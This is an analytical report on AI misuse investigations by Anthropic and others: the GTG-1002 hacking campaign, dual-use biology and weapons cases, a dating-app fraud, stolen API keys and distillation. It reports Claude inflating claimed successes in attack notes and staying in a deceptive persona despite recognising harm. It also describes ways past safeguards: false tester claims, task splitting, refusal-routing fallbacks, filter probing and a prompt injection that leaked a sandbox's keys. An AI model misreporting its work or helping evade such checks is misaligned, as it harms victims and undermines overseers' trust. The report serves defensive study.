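| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to scan networks, test passwords and search databases | Content | An authorised security test |
| Claims to work for a security firm | Content | The claim is true |
| Thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second | Behaviour | An automated coding tool |
| The same work continuing over several days | Behaviour | A large software project |
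| Far more data going into the model than text coming out | Behaviour | A company analysing its own records |
| About 30 targets, including government agencies in several countries | Both, across many accounts | A very large testing firm with a contract for each target |

A high request rate is weaker evidence of abuse than it sounds, because software sends most API requests anyway. Anthropic originally wrote in its summary of the case that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so the rate shows that software was sending the requests. In its report, Anthropic cites the rate to show how much Claude did on its own, not as the reason for the alarm.

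The list of targets is the most damning item, but nobody could see the full list until someone had connected the accounts.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule would probably have caught the group sooner, but it would also flag nearly every security professional who uses the model. Anthropic's later experience with Fable 5 shows how much that can hinder defenders.

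### Ten days of investigation

Investigators spent the next ten days working out how large the operation was. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for part of that time, up to about three and a half weeks after the first confirmed attack.

Anthropic could not have learned from the first alarm which break-ins had succeeded. Claude had written detailed notes on each stage of the attack for the operators, much as the police user in OpenAI's case had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports. Such notes are useful to investigators, but Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had, so investigators had to check the notes before confirming any intrusion. They also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

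Investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data, so human and automated work were hard to separate on Anthropic's side too.

To support the attribution, Graham cited technical evidence from the network that hid the group's traffic, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, added that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, but said he could not reveal all the evidence. The working hours are among the weakest evidence, as in OpenAI's Korean-language malware case, and a careful group could fake them.

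A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution when that article appeared.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, thought two weeks was fast given how hard the campaign was to detect, but slow compared with the attack. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, he based part of this argument on the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had already corrected. His point holds without that figure. Operators who worked from nine to six on weekdays would have had about 90 hours in those two weeks, enough for more than 20 four-hour break-in attempts in a row, and the framework could attack several targets at once.

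Lee also argued that the victims' security teams never saw the early stages because these took place inside the AI system, but this is only partly true. Claude wrote its attack code out of the victims' sight, but it also scanned their networks, which leaves traces in their logs. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see the planning and connect the attacks, since each victim would have seen only the attack on its own network.

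### Missing evidence and doubts about autonomy

Many security professionals disliked Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. He also pointed out that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools can detect them. One consultant summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

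Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing avoids telling the attackers exactly what Anthropic knows, but it leaves out smaller organisations without an agreement, which may need the most help. It also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account. OpenAI's investigators could point to public posts, whereas almost all the evidence here was in Anthropic's logs and the victims' networks. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing some indicators, including those for the Russian group GTG-20006.

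The other main doubt was how much Claude had done by itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had probably inflated the claim and played down the human role. Klein himself said building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more.

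The figure of 80% to 90% may be accurate, but it covers only the work of carrying out attacks once the framework existed and leaves out the effort of building it. The campaign was therefore less autonomous than the headlines suggested. It was still easy to repeat, because the effort of building the framework matters less each time someone reuses it.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the outputs were. Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) partly answered her questions. It describes an intrusion in which Claude got in through a public web server, collected passwords and keys, moved through the victim's cloud systems and prepared tens of thousands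 of records for removal, after which a person directed the final download. It gives no failure rate, the figure that would best show how well the model carried out attacks.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic did have something to gain from the publicity, since Graham used the case in Congress to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. That is a reason to want more evidence, but it does not show that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the attack.

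Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build something private. "So they did want to be seen," she concluded, perhaps as a message to Washington. That seems unlikely, since the group took so much trouble to hide its traffic. Graham's simpler explanation was that the hackers wanted the best model available.

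### From one case to the next detector

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a similar attacker from shortly before this campaign, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then extort them. This person also posed as an authorised security tester, and put the story in a file that Claude Code consulted throughout. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, along with a second new detection method.

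So when GTG-1002 told a similar story in September, the company already knew about the trick. It is unclear whether either new detector was ready by then or helped raise the alarm. If one did, the earlier case helped the company stop this one sooner. Otherwise, the company knew the method but still took up to two weeks to stop it.

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers again and expanded its detection to cover the new attack pattern. It also started work on early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and on better ways to investigate operations spread across many accounts.

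### A year of banned accounts

Single cases are a poor guide to what a detector should look for, because each attacker has peculiar habits. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a better guide, Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse over a year. Automated safeguards and investigators both helped find these accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are only some of those Anthropic banned.

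For each account, the team summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The team then gave each account a risk score out of 100:

- Up to 35 points for the threat, which covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points for how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the user could automate it.
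- Up to 30 points for the actual or possible impact.

Security teams traditionally score risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because a zero in any factor makes the whole product zero. For example, a user may clearly mean harm and have built working malware, but have no known victims. With invented scores of 30, 30 and 0, the sum is 60 and the product is 0. A provider would want to notice this user before there was a victim. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

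The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, which the company was changing during the year, so changes in scoring may account for some of the rise.

Users' requests changed much less than the risk categories did. Between the two halves of the year, attempts to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. If many users scored just below the line between low and medium risk, a small change in behaviour could have moved a lot of them over it. The rise from 33% to 56% is worrying, but it does not mean that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous, and it does not show whether there were more of them.

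### Why counting techniques fails

Investigators used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled, well-funded group. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled users in its sample used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk. Skill was little better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score.

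GTG-1002 is the clearest example. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, and several low-risk users had more than 30. A detector that ranked accounts by the variety of their hacking requests would have put this group among the crowd. (The score of 100 is not independent proof of the danger, since Anthropic designed the scale after it had investigated the case.)

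How people used the model was more informative. Two thirds of the accounts used it to write malware, which is mostly preparation. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a predictor.

GTG-1002 stood out even more because its framework linked one step to the next with little human help. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it.

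### Training a machine on an investigator's findings

After the study, Anthropic updated its classifiers and probes to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. It is also developing signals for behaviour the catalogue misses, such as long chains of actions without human input and a model choosing for itself where to go next in a network.

Investigation can correct the labels that a classifier learns from. A reviewer would often have marked a single GTG-1002 network scan as harmless, but an investigator who has reconstructed the campaign knows that the scan was part of a break-in.

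But changing the label to "harmful" would teach the classifier to block network administrators, who send the same request every day. The label has to apply to the whole sequence, such as a scan followed by stolen passwords and then a search through somebody else's database. A probe might recognise such a sequence within one long session, because the model's activations reflect what came earlier in the conversation. It would have much more trouble with steps spread across different accounts, as many of GTG-1002's were.

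As with OpenAI's published cases, each success may also mostly help investigators find similar attackers. All 832 accounts belonged to people who got caught, and the selection favoured those whose activity left plenty of detail. Investigating some accounts chosen at random would help, but it would intrude on innocent customers' privacy.

The study gives no before-and-after figures for the new classifiers and probes, so their effect is hard to judge. Anthropic's September 2026 report is not very encouraging, because by then GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, some of them using stolen API keys. Much of the framework that had been hard to build was also available as free software.

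The hacking cases in that report ran from December 2025 to August 2026, and all of them used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, the models with its strictest cyber safeguards. That may mean the safeguards work, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of those nine months.

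## Biology, weapons and fraud cases of 2026: harm not visible in a single request

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Judged as a single exchange, the block was a complete success. Investigators' later findings were less reassuring, according to the September 2026 report in which Anthropic also covers its recent hacking cases.

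### Where a blocked grant application led

The researchers wanted to study changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the application suggested that civilians would do it, but the laboratory was at a military research institute. Chikungunya also circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. The subject and the institute together worried Anthropic's staff enough to open a threat investigation, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application.

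Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent their traffic through American servers to disguise where it came from, and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic reports that the grant request would normally have gone through this platform, but does not explain why it took another route. The discovery may have been partly luck. If the request had gone through the platform, a classifier could still have blocked it, but investigators might have had no text in which to find the military institute.

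The platform's developers were easier to watch than its customers because they did their own programming with Claude through resellers and fake accounts that the zero-data-retention arrangement did not cover. They described their academic research customers as sensitive to Anthropic's blocks. To keep these customers happy, they built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered the requests.

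Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks the developers were using new consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The developers then improved their routing. Before releasing a new version, they tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code. The developers had described the task as reducing excessive refusals, which sounds ordinary because many honest customers want a second model to take over when the first refuses. Anthropic offers such a fallback for Fable 5.

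The new routing also made the platform harder to detect. A blocked grant application had exposed it in May, but if the routing works as intended, the next such application will never reach Anthropic, so another company would have to notice it.

Meanwhile the chikungunya research went on, and Claude helped edit papers or reports about it. These mainly described functions the altered viruses had lost, whereas the grant application had described functions they would gain. That wording may have got the documents past the classifier, although Anthropic does not say so directly. Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifier had stopped every relevant exchange in May, but the researchers were able to use Claude for the same project a few weeks later.

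### Four other biology projects

The classifier had less effect in Anthropic's other four biology cases.

| Research | What the classifier did | What Claude did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
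| An atlas of venom molecules, with software to optimise them | Let most of it through, by design | Helped develop the atlas and the software |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through, by design | Helped with the research and the quarterly progress reports |

Bird flu of this type has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher's plan involved mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, which is the kind of work Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop. All of the exchanges therefore took place on models from the company's weakest class, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5.

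Anthropic counts this as a success for the classifiers, and it mostly was. The researcher moved to another weak model when the first became unavailable, which fits the idea that the stronger ones weren't useful. But the company is generous in calling the help "primarily clerical", since the help included designing studies and prioritising experiments. The researcher also sent and received thousands of messages over several weeks before anyone stopped the work.

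The poxvirus case is more troubling. The applicant proposed to find genes that shut down one of the body's antiviral defences, then confirm that deleting such a gene makes the virus milder in mice. Vaccine developers routinely weaken viruses, but anyone who learns which gene disables the defence could also preserve the effect, strengthen it or transfer it to another virus. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, and no classifier intervened.

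Fable 5's stricter biology filter would probably not have helped, because by August its fallback for virology was Opus 5, the model that wrote this draft.

The warning signs were much clearer in the account than in the application, and an investigator could have justified closing the account without knowing anything about poxviruses. Someone had created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The reseller logged in through proxies also used by a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

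In the venom project, the researcher was looking for painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This aim is plausible, and Anthropic itself has cited captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. But the atlas also included starting points for molecules that paralyse, some of them related to toxins under export control.

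The toxin project also had stated medical aims. Its most suspicious feature was that the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. A scientist with something to hide would do that, but so might one who feared a competitor would publish first.

### Intent that the text does not contain

Anthropic built its older biology classifier mainly to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. The venom and toxin researchers were professionals working on new compounds, so the classifier worked as intended when it didn't flag them. A wider filter would have flagged them along with everyone developing a drug by the same methods. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that a classifier in those fields "cannot simultaneously enable benefit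 and prevent harm".

Better training data would not solve this, because the missing information is often not in the text, and sometimes even the user doesn't know it. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion. If one of those scientists had asked an AI model for help, the request could have been completely honest, and the work would still have gone into a weapon.

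People who openly say they want to cause harm are usually not very sophisticated, so a provider that relies on stated intent will do best against the people least able to carry out a plan.

Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes that check accounts and institutions and keep enough data to spot misuse. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for select institutions with service agreements. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI assesses an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

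Vetting would have stopped the users with anonymous email addresses. It would be less useful against a well-run state laboratory, which may have excellent biosafety and many respectable publications. A provider can refuse such a laboratory because of its country, but that is a political judgement about the government more than an assessment of the scientist.

The poxvirus, venom and toxin researchers all used generally available models and got most of what they asked for. Vetting will prevent similar misuse only if Anthropic also withdraws that help from people who haven't been vetted, including a toxicologist at a small college who has never needed permission before. Anthropic proposes vetting for "frontier" capabilities, and as models improve it will have to keep deciding which older capabilities still belong in that category.

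### Searching by institution

Anthropic also tried searching by institution. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that the company did not say how many had that potential.

This kind of search produces few enough results for people to read. If each effort took an investigator three days to understand, which is a guess, five people could get through all 35 in a month. By contrast, the classifiers in the earlier hypothetical example raised 500,000 flags a day.

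The search resembles Microsoft's method of starting from a known hacker's server, but an institutional affiliation is a much weaker clue, because a state research institute may employ hundreds of scientists whose work has nothing to do with weapons. Searching by institution also misses anyone who hides their affiliation well, and it can't cover prompts that Anthropic never kept. The figure of 35 is therefore probably a minimum, but it isn't an estimate of misuse, since even the worrying projects may have been legitimate.

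### Missiles and magnetometers

In biology, a single document can be ambiguous. In Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, users often made sure that no single document contained enough information to judge it.

One group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two other missile programmes, including a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, concludes from the context that it was the Houthi militia. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers and ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

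Much of that code would have looked like civilian drone software, because any self-flying machine must estimate its position and stay stable. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session showed it in full. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

Eventually the group test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But before the ban, the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

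Splitting up work helped abusers in other fields too. An Iranian user building spying tools and fake login pages spread the project over 16 free accounts and divided it into harmless-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided tasks, but acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent when the user later split the work into smaller sessions. Refusing nine in ten would look excellent on a benchmark, but that figure covers only the requests a careful attacker has the least reason to send.

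Sometimes a project's purpose becomes clearer only as the work goes on. A user in China had Claude help build software that ranks radar sites and air defence batteries as targets, and developed it through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The earlier versions were already military software, but the new default made it much easier to see which war the user had in mind.

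The hardest of these cases to detect from individual requests involved no engineering. Someone claiming to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft emails asking for quotes, and write tender documents. Thousands of purchasing departments send requests like these every day. The items sought included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew.

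Some of the goods had innocent explanations. The user claimed that the magnetometers were for biomedical work, and a separate contract was for building a hospital, though for a unit of the Russian National Guard. But the user's own briefings to a director settled the matter. In them, the user described the purchases as a way around European trade controls and proposed to route goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". The emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. Claude drafted both the emails and the briefings, so anyone who read both could see the contradiction.

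OpenAI's investigators had been similarly lucky with the police user's status reports. If the buyer had written the internal memos without AI, Anthropic would have seen little more than price enquiries. Even with the memos, investigators could not confirm whether the final customers for some orders belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

Anthropic is vague about how it found the six weapons cases. It attributes four of them, including the one in Yemen, to its "internal investigations into suspected weapons development", without saying whether a person or a classifier first flagged the activity. The company used the findings to improve its safeguards and has since launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. This order suggests that people detected the weapons activity first, whereas a classifier was first in the chikungunya case.

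### A dating app that looked like role-play

In the fraud case with the most victims, each conversation looked almost ordinary on its own. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users, mainly Americans, believed they were chatting with real people. About three in four of the profiles were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these AI characters, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Once users had used up a quota of messages, they had to pay for more.

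The studio instructed Claude to play a character, avoid requests for photos or video calls, and never disclose that it was automated. A legitimate companion app might give similar instructions because its customers want the chatbot to stay in character, but those customers know they are talking to a machine. The studio advertised its service in an app store as fully human, and a classifier reading the API traffic had no access to that advertisement.

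In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Those passages would have been useful to a monitor that could find them among more than two million messages, but nearly all of the sampled exchanges contained no such reasoning.

The studio also arranged for human checks to fail. It recruited real people to appear on video calls and follow users on social media, so a suspicious user who asked for proof could get it. Another AI company's model suggested replies for these workers to send. According to the developers' own documents, part of the app's interface switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing it.

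An investigator could have learned a great deal by downloading one of the apps and comparing its sales pitch with the instructions it sent to Claude. That takes perhaps an hour, but someone first has to pick this account out of all the others running chat characters. Anthropic found that most of the studio's accounts were affiliated with Chinese proxy networks, and its general checks for account abuse often lead it to shut down such accounts. Those checks may be better at finding such a scheme than any classifier trained to recognise romance fraud.

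### Who may have been wrongly banned

In all of these cases, someone had to judge what a pattern meant, and some of those judgements could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this most clearly in the biology cases. It describes the people involved as working scientists, does not claim that they intended harm, and withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could harm them.

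Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. He was still concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work. Volz reports that Anthropic chose to be cautious because missing real malice could have severe consequences.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the evidence supports much less than some readers might assume. He told Gounder that all of the germs involved cause disease somewhere in the world today, and that the American military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. He would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's ties, who paid for the work, and any other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme before judging whether a project belonged to one.

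He was similarly careful about the fake accounts and disguised locations. The users might have wanted secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or they might just have been scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

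Evasion weighed heavily in Anthropic's selection of cases. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in all five biology cases the company suspected a link to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate steps to hide location and identity, or both. But a scientist in a banned country has to hide to use Claude at all. Nearly everyone who uses it in those countries is therefore hiding, so an investigator can learn very little from that about who is dangerous.

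Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence who read the report before publication, described the people in these cases as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a claim Anthropic had not made. If a well-informed reader can go that far about anonymous scientists, it is easy to see why the company did not publish their names. But without the names, Koblentz and other outsiders can't look up the publication records that might clear them.

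Anthropic closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. This was convenient because investigators had to prove only where the users were, not what the toxins were for. It probably also reduced the risk of banning someone who had not broken the rule cited. But it means the bans are no evidence that Anthropic was right about the biology. The rule also gives investigators wide discretion. Nearly everyone who logs in from an unsupported country breaks it, so investigators can remove any of these users and will mostly remove the ones they happen to look at.

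A low standard of proof is defensible for a ban, because losing Claude is a nuisance for a virologist, who can use several other models to edit a grant application. Telling a government that the virologist may be working on weapons is far more serious, and Anthropic did share its findings with government authorities in the chikungunya case. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence for such a report than for a ban, particularly since the five case descriptions mention no appeal by any of the scientists.

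Bans on weak evidence are also harder to defend because they don't reliably stop the work. Klein told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too troublesome. A consultant in Mali, for example, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the system kept running on local models after the ban. People with the least at stake are probably the most likely to give up after losing an account.

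Bans can also reach people who did nothing suspicious. When Anthropic closed the reseller's account in the poxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated customers lost access along with the one who wanted the grant. Another example involves a small team of Russian freelancers who used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The software's design let a drone choose a target, including a person, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

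Anthropic said that in its weapons development cases it banned every account it could link to the actor. In the drone case, that meant banning nine accounts, only one of which had been used for weapons. If the other eight had stayed open, the team could have moved the project to one of them the same afternoon. The users were also in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Judged by team, the ban was entirely correct, but its effect on individuals is unclear because Anthropic does not say how many people held the accounts. If it was one or two, nobody innocent lost anything, but if it was nine, some of them may have known nothing about the drones.

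## Stolen API keys and fake account networks

Unlike the drone developers, who used their own accounts, a hacker with a stolen API key uses someone else's, so banning the account cuts off the victim of the theft.

An API key is a string of random characters (52 of them on Microsoft's Azure) that a customer's software sends with every request. Anyone who has the string can use the account. The provider bills the customer for the thief's requests and records them under the customer's name. The provider can't judge the thief by whatever made the account look trustworthy, such as its age, payment history and any identity check, because all of it describes the customer.

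In its September 2026 report, Anthropic lists three things a thief gains from a key: something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover. Cover matters most for detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends 20,000 requests a day and a thief adds 100. Traffic rises by 0.5%, too little for anyone to notice. Even if a classifier flags 40 of the thief's requests, that is only 0.2% of the account's traffic, and a security firm's normal work could easily produce the same rate.

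Possible signs of a stolen API key include requests that suddenly come from an unfamiliar server, arrive at unusual hours, or lack the user identifiers that the customer normally attaches. But a customer that moves to a new cloud host can produce the same signs. Only the customer knows for certain which requests are its own, so emailing to ask could establish whether the key was stolen when a classifier cannot.

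### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate images that its rules forbid. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), an investigation then revealed that the keys were stolen. Microsoft doesn't say whether a classifier or a person noticed the images first, but the images raised suspicion and people then discovered the theft.

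That order can miss a theft. Microsoft later traced three users who had apparently used the stolen access without making anything that broke its content rules. If all the group's customers had done the same, the images would have given Microsoft no reason to investigate.

Members of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed in public, then resold access to the accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them at various prices; and users, who mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities.

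The service relied on two programs. One, called de3u, let users request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model through a simple page. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that forwarded users' requests to Microsoft with a stolen key and collected the results. Users therefore needed no key or technical skill. De3u also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting risky prompts, and it reported each time the content filter rejected one. This helped the group work out which prompts would get through.

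Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public in January, members of the operation began guessing at one another's identities. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else. One email described a rival proxy with over 3,500 users, but the sender had a grudge and isn't a reliable source for that number.

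In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing criminal referrals.

Unlike a ban, the lawsuit took away a website, gave Microsoft legal tools for identifying people, and frightened at least some members into informing on others. It was also slow and expensive. Microsoft sued five months after the discovery, and staff and outside lawyers spent months on the case. Seizing one website could not remove the method from circulation, because versions of the proxy were in code repositories and worked with several companies' models.

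### Hacking on other people's keys

By 2026 hackers were collecting keys on a much larger scale. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. The affiliates also stole AI keys during break-ins and switched their own attack work to those keys. They used one key for about three weeks, and it helped them break into a French retail chain. A seven-day limit on keys, which Anthropic now sets for most vetted cybersecurity users, would have cut their access to a week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

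A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic login details for resale. In a similar scheme, the software stayed on the victim's computer and collected new login sessions after the provider had reset the account, so replacing the key does little to help such a victim.

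The clearest case of an attacker using stolen keys as cover is GTG-50029, Anthropic's label for a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker. For a month in the spring of 2026, the hacker worked alone, using only stolen keys, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacker wrote a scanner that searched for keys in public containers, which are packages of ready-to-run software that developers share online. A local proxy then rotated requests among the working keys, so the attack mixed with several customers' legitimate traffic.

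The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. From one, a campaign management platform, the hacker stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The hacker combined the stolen data with earlier leaks in a search engine called "fafsearch", which let visitors search by name for people connected to a political movement.

Because the hacker rotated the keys, no single account contained the whole campaign. To see all of it, Anthropic had to connect requests made under unrelated customers' names. An unusual word such as "fafsearch" could link them, as an odd hashtag did for OpenAI's investigators, but Anthropic does not disclose how it found this hacker.

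A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, targeted the AI industry. The attacker fed text containing hidden instructions to an AI vendor's automated sandbox, a closed environment for testing. These instructions caused the sandbox to reveal the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several providers' models. The attacker's system then switched from its own keys to the vendor's and kept attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets.

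In a follow-up, the attacker tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to it, but all of them failed. Targeting AI companies still made sense, because firms that test or resell models may have better access than an anonymous criminal could get by applying.

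### Reseller networks and copied models

Reseller networks also use fake accounts to hide who is using a model. They send many customers' requests through accounts opened with false identities and stolen or disposable payment cards, and add stolen keys when they can get them. Some customers are in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service, including the virologists on the platform behind the chikungunya case.

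Anthropic says AI companies in China are also customers, and accuses them of distillation on an industrial scale. Companies commonly and legally use distillation to copy their own models into smaller ones. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it secretly with Claude, against its terms. These rivals mostly want the reasoning Claude writes out before an answer, because a weaker model can learn from the steps as well as the result.

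Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's September report accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
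| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count, but bought transcripts from data vendors |

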